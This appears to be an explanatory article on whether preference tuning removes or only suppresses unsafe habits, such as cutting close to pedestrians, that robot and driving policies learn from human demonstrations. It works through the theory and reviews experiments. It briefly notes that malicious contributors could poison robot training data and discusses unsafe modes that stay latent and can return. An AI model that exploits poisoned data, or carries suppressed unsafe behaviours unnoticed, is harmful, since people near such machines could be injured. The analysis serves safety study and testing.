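# Whether preference tuning removes unsafe behaviours that a policy learned from human demonstrations

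## What it means for a behaviour to be suppressed or removed

Preference tuning trains a machine-learning system on judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers of robots, driving systems and game-playing agents often apply it to a network that has already learned to act by imitating recordings of people. Those recordings contain careless and dangerous acts as well as competent ones, and tuning usually makes the dangerous acts rarer. However, it may not remove them from the network, and they may come back when the surroundings, the inputs or the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change.

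For example, a company might use a robot to deliver meals along city pavements. Human operators steer it remotely at first, and some of them cut close to pedestrians when they are running late, in perhaps 3 of every 100 encounters. The company trains a network on the operators' recordings, and the robot learns to cut close as well. The company then asks reviewers to pick the better clip from each of many pairs, and tunes the network on their answers until the robot cuts close in only 1 of every 5,000 encounters. Someone must now decide whether the robot may work outside a school in a city where nobody has tested it. The lower rate is encouraging, but the company measured it only on certain streets and with one version of the software.

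The robot and its numbers are hypothetical, but it is built in an ordinary way. Coco, a delivery-robot company, describes its latest model as a shift from human-guided robots to full autonomy, and attributes the model's abilities to data from millions of miles of operation. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation network trained on about 50 hours of remote driving with Coco's robots. In street trials where a pedestrian walked across the robot's path, it avoided the pedestrian 76% of the time, compared with 29% for the better of two comparison models. The paper does not report that operators habitually passed too close to people, but it does treat operators' habits as a problem. The researchers deleted stretches with undesirable motions, such as driving backwards, and re-timed each path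 to a constant speed to even out differences between operators. Re-timing would remove a hurried operator's speed but leave a path that passes too close to pedestrians mostly unchanged.

### How unsafe acts enter the training data

A policy, or behaviour model, is a network that maps observations to actions. Imitation learning trains it on demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of sensor readings and human actions. In the usual form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the weights so that each recorded action becomes more probable given the observations that led up to it (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robot policies). This objective does not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

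A policy trained by imitation copies behaviours roughly in proportion to their share of the data. Suppose that in a given kind of situation the operators cut close in a share p of the recordings, and the policy cuts close with probability q. The average training loss is then −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p. If p is 3 in 100, the ideal imitator cuts close 3 times in 100. A policy that never cut close would have an infinite loss on those three recordings, so imitation alone penalises the safe behaviour. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a game agent that chose each of three exits about as often as human players did. They expect such agents to pick up the conduct of "novice or malicious players" as well.

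The match is only rough, for two reasons. First, each situation has its own share p. If operators hurry mainly in the dinner rush, the policy will cut close mainly on crowded pavements, and an average over quiet streets will hide it. Second, small errors accumulate during a run and carry the robot into positions that no operator recorded, where the demonstrations don't determine a proportion.

Hurry is only one source of bad demonstrations. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that demonstrators range from novices to experts, but mainstream imitation methods treat every demonstration as equally ideal. They used 300 recordings of a robot arm fitting a square nut, 50 from each of six operators, graded good, ok or bad. A filter trained on a labelled portion found 43 of the 50 best recordings in the rest when the operators were familiar. Such quality grades measure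 how well a person did the task, so a quick and slightly reckless demonstration could still count as good. Checking is harder in large collections such as Open X-Embodiment, which many robot developers use and which holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Li and colleagues warn that robot training data often come from unvetted sources, which also lets malicious contributors add their own data.

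Tesla had to deal with an unsafe human habit of this sort. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software learned from videos of customers' cars, and according to Elon Musk it contains no code for stopping at stop signs. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Tesla's finding that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, so a faithful imitator of those drivers would roll through nearly every one. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the signs because regulators insisted on it. During the drive that Musk streamed, the car nevertheless slowed at one stop sign and drove over the painted line without stopping. This single lapse does not show whether the old habit had survived the special training or the car had misjudged the junction, and Kothari does not report which training method Tesla used.

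Tesla also filtered its data. According to a biography of Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023), human labellers graded customers' clips, and Tesla trained only on situations that drivers had handled well. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Filtering helps when good examples are plentiful, but only one stop in 200 at stop signs is proper, which leaves labellers very little to keep.

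An earlier Tesla "rolling stop" looked much the same to a bystander, but Tesla's engineers had designed it. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) describes a feature that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph when seven listed conditions held, including that the car had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature with a software release. "Removed" needs a definition because a programmed behaviour can be switched off in the code, whereas a learned habit is usually spread over weights that also produce the rest of the driving.

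Human corrections can also contain bad habits. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,162 episodes in which drivers took over from the self-driving software of production vehicles. Drivers often step in late, so a network that imitates the raw logs may learn to react late too. The researchers therefore created alternative paths by shifting the recorded corrections earlier in half-second steps and varying the car's own plans. They used a scoring network, trained partly on takeovers as signs of undesirable driving, to choose the paths that would replace the recorded ones as training targets. In simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, the deployed model succeeded 70.87% of the time, the model that imitated the raw logs 75.30%, and the model trained on the revised targets 81.60%. Imitating the raw logs still helped, so the late reactions seem to have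 limited the gain rather than made the car worse. But an overall success rate does not separate late reactions from other failures, so it does not show how much of the lateness remained.

### Modes, and the kinds of policy that produce them

A policy that meets a pedestrian may slow down, swing wide or squeeze past. Each of these is a mode, one of several distinct ways the policy may act in the same situation. The sidewalk network of He and colleagues makes its modes visible by proposing many candidate paths at once and assigning a confidence to each.

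An unsafe mode is a behaviour that the policy learned from demonstrations and that either can cause harm or has been ruled out by the operator. The recordings alone do not show which behaviours are unsafe. In its *Article 39* safety dashboard, Tesla describes its network as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans", and asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases when the surrounding traffic does. Whether this human habit counts as an unsafe mode or a feature depends on the rule applied.

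A network that outputs a single averaged action works badly when there are several modes, since the average of passing a pedestrian on the left and on the right is a path straight into the pedestrian. Developers mostly use three designs that avoid this. A policy with discrete action tokens cuts each movement into a fixed set of steps and treats each step like a word in a sentence. The network gives each possible next step a probability, and the software picks one. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several passes. A flow policy learns a continuous path from noise to action and usually needs fewer passes, which suits fast and delicate work with robot hands. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a vision-language model that turns images and an instruction into robot actions, can use any of these designs.

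How a tester can look for an unsafe mode depends on the policy's design. If the policy outputs tokens, the tester can read the probability of each token and multiply these to get the probability of a sequence. A diffusion or flow policy doesn't provide such a list of probabilities. The mode it produces depends on the starting noise, so an unsafe mode corresponds to some region of noise, perhaps a very small one, that still leads to it.

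### The two routes of preference tuning

Both routes start from the reference policy, which is the policy before tuning, and from judgements about pairs of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the policy in the world or in a simulator.

On the longer route, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score the preferred rollout in each pair higher than the other. They then let the policy act, score its behaviour with the reward model, and adjust the policy's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This second step is reinforcement learning, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the reference policy. Jelley and colleagues took this route with their game agent.

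Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model or trial runs. It adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred behaviour relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured against the reference policy. *DriveDPO* (2025) applies DPO to a driving policy to favour trajectories that are human-like and safe over ones that are human-like but risky, which is almost the same problem as the delivery robot's. The rejected trajectory is sometimes an unsafe one close to the preferred one, so that the policy has to learn a fine distinction. Tuning raised the policy's overall score on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, from 88.8 to 90.0.

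*VL-DPO* (2026) tunes a driving model on preferences judged by a vision-language model, with up to 11 comparisons per scene. The driving model scored 7.44 on a human-preference measure after DPO alone, 7.84 after further imitation of the trajectory that people liked best, and 8.16 after both. Preference tuning worked best in this case when added to imitation, which suggests that the tuned policy still draws on the behaviours it copied.

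Scores like these rise by the same amount whether a risky trajectory becomes rare or disappears. There are also reasons to expect it to become rare rather than disappear. Reviewers can compare only the situations they are shown, and the constraint tying the tuned policy to the reference policy keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical account, tuning scales down the probability of a behaviour but never to exactly zero.

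### Suppressed, removed, and three questions about them

A behaviour is suppressed when tuning has made it rare under the tested conditions, but a small change to the conditions, inputs or weights can bring it back. It is removed when it is no easier to elicit than in a comparable policy that never learned it. Recurrence is the return of a suppressed behaviour after such a change.

The definition of "removed" includes a comparison because almost any capable network could learn to pass close to pedestrians if someone trained it to. Restoring the habit therefore proves little unless we know how hard it would be to teach it to a policy that had never learned it. The natural comparison is with a filtered-data control, a policy trained in the same way on demonstrations from which the developers had deleted the unsafe mode. Suppose that 200 clips of close passing restore the habit in the tuned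 delivery robot, while the control needs 20,000 to learn it. The tuned robot had then kept most of what it learned from the hurried operators. If both need 20,000, the habit has been removed, even though each robot can still acquire it. Removal does not require a rate of zero, because the control may sometimes pass too close by mistake.

Discussions of tuned policies easily confuse three questions. The first is how often the robot cuts close. Counting rollouts gives the residual rate, which applies only to the stated streets, instruction and sampling settings. The second is how small a change brings the habit back. To find out, a tester has to change something, such as the street, the wording of the instruction or a few of the weights, and see what the robot does. The third is whether the network still encodes the behaviour, which requires examining its weights or its internal activity during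 a run.

The three questions can have different answers. A robot may pass too close to people in none of 10,000 test encounters, yet start doing so again after an afternoon of unrelated training. Encoding is the hardest of the three to interpret. A robot that reliably keeps its distance from people probably has to represent what "too close" would be, so a trace of close passing inside the network does not necessarily mean the robot is inclined to do it. Failure to find a trace may only mean that the tool used to look for it is weak. Whether a behaviour is suppressed or removed depends on how easily it returns, and the residual rate and the internal evidence are only indirect evidence of that.

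Whether a behaviour is suppressed or removed matters more for a machine that moves than for one that writes, because someone can hold back or delete a harmful paragraph before anybody acts on it. Li and colleagues observe that no content filter can correct a misapplied surgical tool or a car that has ignored a pedestrian, and that a slow safety check can make even a correct decision useless. An early error can also spoil the rest of a long sequence of movements. The difference is one of degree, since written advice can injure people too. But a robot on the street also meets small changes that nobody arranged, such as rain on the lens, a new neighbourhood or a software update. Suppose a fleet of the hypothetical delivery robots passes pedestrians 50,000 times a day. At the tuned rate, ten of those would be close passes. If a move to another city brought back the operators' old rate, there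 would be 1,500 on the first day, before anyone had counted them.

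## Calculate how far preference tuning lowers an unwanted behaviour

If training reaches the best policy its objective allows, the standard theory of preference tuning predicts exactly how often a behaviour will occur afterwards. That frequency depends on how common the behaviour was before tuning, and on how strongly the reviewers' judgements count against it relative to the penalty for changing the policy. Real training often misses this optimum, but the predicted frequency gives a baseline for judging how far off it is.

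### The best policy under a penalty for drift

Take a single situation, such as a pedestrian ahead, and let y be a behaviour the robot might produce in it. Write ref(y) for the probability of y under the reference policy and r(y) for the reward that the reward model assigns to it. Tuning searches for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π, ref)

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under π of log(π(y)/ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from this objective. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write out the proof of its solution,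 which is short:

1. Divide the objective by β and merge its two terms into one average under π, that of log(ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)).
2. The products ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to one. Call their sum Z, and define tuned(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does add up to one.
3. The objective has now become log Z − KL(π, tuned). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two policies are the same. The best π is therefore tuned(y).

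Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this result as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, the tuned policy starts from the behaviours learned from demonstrations, and the reward only changes how likely each one is.

To compare an unsafe mode with a safe one, divide the formula for the first by the formula for the second. Z cancels, and what remains is

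odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(−g), where g = (r(safe) − r(unsafe)) / β

The odds here are the probability of the unsafe mode divided by the probability of the safe mode. Since exp(−g) is positive for every finite g, a behaviour that has a nonzero probability before tuning still has one afterwards.

### A habit with a 20% share

Suppose that a robot passes too close in 20% of encounters before tuning, and that all its other behaviours earn the same reward. The odds start at 0.25. If the robot meets 1,000 pedestrians a day, and each encounter is independent of the others, the formula gives these results:

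| g | Share after tuning | Close passes per day | Days with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 200 | all |
| 3 | 1.2% | 12 | practically all |
| 6 | 0.062% | 0.62 | 46% |
| 30 | about 2 in 10¹⁴ | about 2 in 10¹¹ | about 1 in 43 billion |

Independence is a convenient but unrealistic assumption. If close passes cluster on crowded evenings, the same number will fall on fewer days. For comparison, the odds of a close pass fell about 155-fold for the delivery robot that went from 3 close passes in 100 encounters to 1 in 5,000, which corresponds to a g of about 5.

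The size of g depends partly on the share of reviewers who prefer the safe clip. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a reviewer prefers one behaviour to another depends only on the difference between the two behaviours' rewards. If a share p of reviewers prefers the safe clip, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so a gap of 3 means that about 95% preferred it. Dividing that gap by a β of 1, 0.5 or 0.1 gives a g of 3, 6 or 30. The same reviewer answers can therefore leave one close pass in every 80 encounters or practically none, depending on the β that the developers chose.

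Label errors shrink the gap. Suppose everyone prefers the safe clip but the software records 1 answer in 100 backwards. The fitted gap is then log 99, or about 4.6, however dangerous the other clip was. With 30% of labels flipped, the gap falls to 0.85, and at a β of 1 the habit drops only from 20% to 9.7%.

Some unsafe behaviours may have no reward gap. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the probabilities in the optimum depend on both the reward and the reference policy. When two behaviours earn equal rewards, tuning leaves their odds the same as in the reference policy, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that lowering β doesn't change this. This matters for hazards that reviewers can't see. If the clips come from a forward camera and the robot bumps people's heels as it turns, both clips in a pair may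 look equally good. That habit would then survive tuning at its old odds, while the visible one nearly disappeared.

### Does a nonzero probability mean that the behaviour survives?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, if the reference policy gives every action some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too. The paper presents this property as an advantage because it keeps the policy from settling on a few outputs. The formula therefore implies that preference tuning never lowers an unsafe behaviour's probability to exactly zero, but this doesn't show that the behaviour stays likely enough to matter for safety.

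One problem is the size of the numbers. At g = 30, the robot in the example would be expected to make only one close pass in well over 100 million years, so its brakes are a more pressing safety concern.

The other problem is that policies which never learned the habit also give it a nonzero probability. Each refinement step of a diffusion policy draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which gives every value some density. A robot trained only on careful demonstrations might aim to pass one metre from people, with a Gaussian spread of 5 centimetres. It would then come within half a metre of them with a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. That probability comes from the Gaussian, not from the operators' haste. The filtered-data control would therefore fail the "not zero" test just as the tuned policy does, so the test cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

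At g = 6, forcing the unsafe mode's share from 0.062% down to exactly zero would lower the objective by only about 0.0006β, and leaving it at 0.5% would lower it by about 0.006β. Tuning gains about 0.98β in total, so a training run can collect more than 99% of the available gain and still leave the unsafe mode eight times as common as the calculation predicts. Because the objective changes so little with the rate of a rare behaviour, a good training score is weak evidence about that rate.

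Korbak and colleagues also describe a target distribution that gives forbidden outputs a probability of exactly zero, which no finite reward gap can do. To encode a rule such as "never", developers can set the reference probability of each forbidden output to zero and rescale the others proportionally so that they sum to one. However, a network trained to approximate this target may not be able to represent the zero exactly.

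There is a better argument that the unwanted behaviour survives tuning. The factor exp(−g) scales the reference policy's odds but doesn't remove them, and g holds only for the situation in which it was calculated. On an unfamiliar street, a smaller gap would bring the odds back towards their old value. This argument concerns only the policy's outputs. Two networks could have identical probabilities in every tested situation even if one had lost the habit and the other had just learned a small correction on top of it.

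### The same optimum without a reward model

DPO aims at the same optimum by a shortcut. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(tuned(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z, so a policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues put this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only differences in reward matter there, so Z cancels again. For a preferred behaviour w and a rejected behaviour l, the loss is

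−log σ( β log[π(w)/ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/ref(l)] )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Training averages this loss over all pairs, and a pair counts for more when the current policy ranks its two behaviours wrongly. At the start, when the policy equals the reference, the weight on a pair is one half. By the time the implied reward gap has reached 3, the weight is below 5%. The push against a rejected mode fades as the policy learns to avoid it.

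A diffusion policy needs a different form of the loss, because nobody can easily read off the probability of its final action. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, a method for tuning robot diffusion policies, treat the whole chain of K refinement steps as one decision. Its probability is the product of the step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

−log σ( β Σₖ log[π(wₖ₋₁ | wₖ, s) / ref(wₖ₋₁ | wₖ, s)] − β Σₖ log[π(lₖ₋₁ | lₖ, s) / ref(lₖ₋₁ | lₖ, s)] )

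Here s is the robot's observation, k runs from 1 to K, and wₖ is the preferred action with k refinements still to go. (Vatsa and colleagues also include a temperature for how consistent the reviewers are, which β absorbs here.) Since every step is Gaussian, each log-ratio reduces to a comparison of squared errors, as *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows for image generators. The loss falls when the tuned network's advantage over the reference at recovering a sample from noise is larger for the preferred sample than for the rejected one, so it can fall even if the network gets worse at recovering both.

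When reviewers compare whole rollouts, Vatsa and colleagues sum this loss over the moments of the rollouts. They assume that each moment of the preferred rollout is likely to be better than the matching moment of the rejected one. That assumption is doubtful when a rollout is rejected for a close pass, which might take up two seconds of a one-minute clip. The other 58 seconds may show good driving, but the loss trains the policy away from that too.

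Their formulation treats the starting noise as part of the situation, so the optimum reweights behaviours separately for each starting noise. This makes little difference if every refinement step adds plenty of fresh noise, because the starting noise then has little effect on the final action. But suppose that the starting noise almost completely determines the behaviour, and that the 20% share of close passes comes from one fifth of the starting noises, each of which leads to a close pass 99.9% of the time. At g = 6, those noises would still produce a close pass about 71% of the time, and the overall share would fall only to about 14%, not to 0.062%. This is an inference from the formula, not a measurement, but it is a reason to be careful about applying the simple odds calculation to policies that refine their actions with little added randomness.

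The longer route, which uses a reward model, needs a similar workaround. In *FDPP*, Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025) tune robot diffusion policies by reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human comparisons. They could not readily calculate the KL divergence between the final actions of the old and new policies, so they penalise an upper bound on it, again a sum over the refinement steps. This bound is at least as large as the divergence itself, so a policy tuned this way may stay closer to its demonstrations than the formula would suggest for the same penalty weight.

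### Where training departs from the formula

The calculation breaks down when reviewers are unanimous, although the result sounds helpful. If everyone prefers the safe behaviour, p equals 1 and the reward gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the DPO optimum then gives the rejected behaviour a probability of zero, whatever the penalty strength β. In a small dataset, reviewers can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer one behaviour, five independent reviewers will all prefer it about a third of the time. In a toy experiment with three possible actions and one comparison for each pair, DPO moved towards always choosing the winner at every penalty strength the researchers tried.

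For the delivery robot, this could drive close passing far below the rate in the table. However, DPO treats every behaviour that never wins a comparison the same way, so a safe manoeuvre that appeared in one clip and lost to a slightly smoother one would also fall towards zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this as overfitting. They propose a variant called identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed shift of 1/(2β) in the log-odds for each compared pair. With a β of 1/12, g is 6. The gap is therefore finite again, and some of the unsafe behaviour remains. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reward models have a similar effect in practice, because developers keep the learned rewards from growing without limit.

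DPO can also make the preferred behaviour less likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected behaviours, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability then goes to other behaviours. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

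They attribute this to how similarly the network represents the two options. Training pushes roughly along the difference between the two representations. If "No" and "Never" have nearly the same representation, their shared meaning cancels out, and the small remaining difference may point towards a word that means the opposite.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. When they tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO solely to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an imitation term to the loss, a common alternative.

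All of these results come from language models, but a robot company could easily create the same conditions. If the robot passes too close 20% of the time before tuning, about a third of randomly drawn pairs contain one safe clip and one unsafe clip. After a round of tuning has cut that share to 0.062%, only about 1 pair in 800 contains an unsafe clip. A second round would then mostly teach the robot to prefer, for example, stopping 1.5 metres from a pedestrian to stopping at 1.2 metres. If the displaced probability went to squeezing past, the second round would undo part of the first. It is uncertain whether two such stops are similar in the way that matters for displacement. Razin and colleagues measured similarity inside the network and found that the number of edits separating two texts did not predict displacement, so the difference between two stopping distances might not predict it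 either.

Fu and colleagues found a related fault in diffusion models. Standard DPO training increased an image generator's error on both the preferred and the rejected images, even as the margin between them widened. Their remedy weakens the update against the rejected image whenever that update would harm the preferred one. For a robot, a larger error on the preferred action means the safe behaviour has become less reliable, which a count of close passes might not show.

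Korbak and colleagues show that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward behaviour, or on several if they tie. They stress that this happens even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective itself, which a KL penalty only counteracts. In this ideal case, the policy would lose any unsafe mode with a lower reward, but it would also lose most of the safe alternatives. A robot that only waits, for example, will get stuck behind someone standing still. If the reward model slightly overrates one kind of near miss, the policy may collapse onto that instead.

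Actual training also stops before reaching the ideal case. For an idealised learner that adjusts a table of probabilities directly, the log-odds shift steadily with training time t, which multiplies the odds by exp(−t × reward gap). This is the earlier formula with 1/t in place of β, so a short run without a penalty leaves about as much of the unwanted behaviour as a long run with one.

Rafailov and colleagues give preventing collapse as one reason for using a KL penalty, while GX-Chen and colleagues say that penalised training often collapses by design. These claims are compatible because the penalty keeps every behaviour's probability above zero but can still let a behaviour become very rare. With a β of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 divides the odds of the lower-reward behaviour by about 22,000. A developer who reads "no collapse" in a method's description therefore learns very little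 about how common the unsafe mode will be.

The departure that is hardest to detect comes from behaviours that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible actions in which reviewers compare only two. The comparisons fix the ratio between the probabilities of those two but don't constrain the third, so infinitely many policies fit the data equally well. Suppose that reviewers compare waiting with swinging wide but never see a close pass. A policy that never passes too close can then have the same loss as one that does so half the time. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this problem as nearly universal in practice, and notes that the pull towards the reference policy also fails. In a real network, the outcome then depends on how training on the compared behaviours changes the others.

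Reinforcement learning with a reward model avoids part of this problem, because it samples behaviours from the policy being trained and the KL penalty applies to all of them. But the reward model must then estimate the value of behaviours that no reviewer judged. If it gives a close pass the same reward as waiting, the optimal policy has the same odds of choosing a close pass over waiting as the policy had before tuning.

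Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these limits in *PREFINE*, where they tuned simulated walking and running robots. They combined a DPO-style loss with imitation of safe actions, and performance dropped sharply without the imitation term. They state that their conclusions assume reasonable coverage of the states the policy visits. Because unsafe examples were deliberately scarce, they drew the alternative action in each comparison from the current policy. They assumed, without checking each case, that this action was worse than a safe recorded action or better than an unsafe one. On one running task, about 70% of the comparisons had contradictory safety labels early in training, and about 62% did later. The method cut safety violations by 60 to 92%, which corresponds to a g of only about 0.9 to 2.5 if violations are rare and each counts as one occurrence of an unsafe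 mode.

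## Measure how often the behaviour still occurs in ordinary use

The calculation gives the rate that ideal training would reach. To find the rate that a real training run reached, a tester has to label the modes in the demonstrations and count how often each one occurs in rollouts of the reference policy and the tuned policy under the same conditions.

Testers need a labelling rule that they can apply to any run, such as "came within half a metre of a person", and a separate category for runs in which no mode appears. If the delivery robot stalls 20 metres short of the pedestrian, it has neither cut close nor passed safely, and counting that run as "safe" makes the tuned policy look better than it is. Testers should fix the rule before watching the tuned policy, because awkward cases are tempting to reclassify afterwards.

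The reference policy needs its own count because imitation only roughly reproduces how often people did the unsafe thing in the demonstrations. Suppose operators cut close in 3% of encounters and the tuned robot does so in 1%. If the reference policy was already at 1%, the tuning did not reduce the rate.

"The same conditions" means the same streets, starting positions, instruction and sampling settings, and, in a simulator, the same random seeds if possible. Otherwise the tester may credit the tuning with a drop in the behaviour that came from quieter streets.

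### A game agent with three exits

Jelley and colleagues measured their agent's behaviour at each stage of training in Bleeding Edge, a team combat game. Players start at one of four points on a small island and run for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads, which throw them onto the main island. The researchers wanted the agent to use the same pad every time, so using either of the other two represented unwanted behaviour.

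| Stage of training | Runs that reached any pad | Choice of pad |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 9,875 hours of general play | 56% | all three, with a bias to the middle |
| Further imitation of 300 selected runs, 100 per pad | 89% | more even, with over 30% of runs at the left pad |
| Preference tuning towards one pad | nearly 100% | almost always the chosen pad |

The second stage changed the proportions before anyone had expressed a preference. A tester who compared the final agent only with the human recordings would have attributed part of the effect of the 300 selected runs to preference tuning.

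A program, rather than human reviewers, ranked the runs used for tuning. It put runs that reached the chosen pad first, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, and ranked faster runs higher within each group. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to score the agent over 9,600 further runs.

This worked well for the left pad. For the right pad, the agent succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training. Of the earlier runs that had reached the right pad, only 1% had started on the right, where half of all runs start. From those starting points the agent almost never did what would have earned the reward, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behaviour that the agent doesn't try. The researchers solved the problem by having the agent imitate the top-scoring 20% of its runs before reinforcement learning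 began.

An average can hide this kind of failure. A 40% success rate could mean 80% from the left-hand starting points and zero from the right-hand ones. Similarly, if the delivery robot rarely slows down at blind corners before tuning, it may still squeeze past there just as often after tuning, even though the overall figures improve. The tester should therefore count the behaviour separately for each kind of starting situation.

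The near-perfect final result is also a poor guide to how much of the network changed. During the extra imitation and the reinforcement learning, Jelley and colleagues updated only the small output network after the main body of the agent. It holds about 1% of the weights, going by the layer sizes they give. The other 99% were identical to those of the agent that used all three pads. The researchers also tried a KL penalty and found it unnecessary, probably because so little of the network could change.

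### What the percentages are out of

Vatsa and colleagues tuned diffusion policies for simulated robot arms on five tasks. For each task they chose one mode as the preferred one, and in four of the five it was a mode that the policy seldom used. These are their results when all the preference labels were correct:

| Task and preferred mode | Preferred share, before → after | Task success, before → after | Runs per evaluation |
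|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid: pass the obstacles on the left | 20% → 88% | 78% → 88% | 100 |
| Pushing: red block to red target | 20% → 68% | 58% → 53% | 100 |
| Sorting: red block before blue | 23% → 38% | 82% → 84% | 50 |
| Aligning: push the box from inside | 82% → 90% | 5% → 12% | 20 |
| Stacking: red, then blue, then green | 26% → 52% | 23% → 29% | 20 |

In the first row, the 12% of runs outside the preferred share were probably failures, not runs in which the robot passed on the right. After tuning, the preferred share and the success rate are both 88%. They also match when the researchers deliberately reversed 20% of the labels (86% for both) or 30% (84% for both). The simplest explanation is that the researchers assigned a side only to successful runs, and that every successful run passed on the left. Before tuning, about 58 runs in 100 succeeded by passing on the right, so on this reading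 the unwanted mode fell from about 58 in 100 to none.

The same subtraction works for the rival methods that Vatsa and colleagues tried on this task. It gives about 2 successful right-hand passes in 100 runs for IPO and about 7 for CPO, another relative of DPO. It gives none for SimPO, a variant without a reference policy, but SimPO succeeded in only 43 runs. A policy that often fails has fewer chances to show an unwanted mode, so a count of zero is weaker evidence that the mode is gone.

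The subtraction does not work for the other tasks, Pushing, Aligning and Stacking, because their preferred share is higher than their success rate. The researchers must have assigned modes to some failed runs or divided by a different total, so the five percentages are not directly comparable. To work out a residual rate, a tester needs the number of runs that showed the unwanted mode and the number in which it could have appeared.

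Preference tuning had a weak effect on sorting, whichever total applies. If every run outside the preferred order counts as unwanted, the odds of the unwanted outcome fell from about 3.4 to 1.6. That is a g of only 0.7, whereas a g of 6 would have divided the odds by about 400. The labels don't explain the weak effect, because the researchers compared every winning run with every losing run, and with correct labels the same order won each time. Training therefore stopped far short of the DPO optimum, where unanimous labels would reduce the odds of the unwanted outcome to zero.

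One possible reason is a setting that protects against label errors. For Sorting, Aligning and Stacking, this setting let the policy disregard up to 45% of the comparisons even when all the labels were correct. But the standard DPO loss performed about as well on correct labels, so the setting can't be the whole explanation.

Aligning and Stacking also had too few runs to measure small changes. In a set of 20 runs, a rise from 82% to 90% is a difference of fewer than two runs.

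### Behaviours closer to real hazards

Most of these modes were harmless stand-ins for unsafe ones, such as a robot arm passing an obstacle on the right or picking up the blue block first. They are convenient to study because they are easy to name in advance and common enough to count. An unsafe habit may be rare from the start and closely tied to skills the robot needs. For example, the operator who cuts close to pedestrians may also be the best at getting through a crowd. The experiments show how far tuning can change the frequency of a mode, but an unsafe mode could be harder to change than a harmless one.

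Chen and colleagues came closer to the real problem. They trained a diffusion policy on human demonstrations to push a T-shaped block onto a target, then declared one corner of the workspace off limits. A person compared 1,024 pairs of situations to train a reward model about the forbidden area. The robot appears to have entered the area in every run before preference tuning and in none afterwards. The results table gives 0% before tuning and 100% after it. These figures are labelled in the text as the share of runs that entered the area, but the rest of the paper makes sense only if they are the share that stayed out.

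When the robot avoided the corner, its average run grew from 58 steps to 120, and its success rate fell from 98% to 90%. With a large KL penalty the robot barely changed its path, as the formula predicts, and with a small one it became much worse at pushing the block. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind the 100% avoidance rate. If there were 50, the robot might still enter the forbidden area in up to about 6% of runs.

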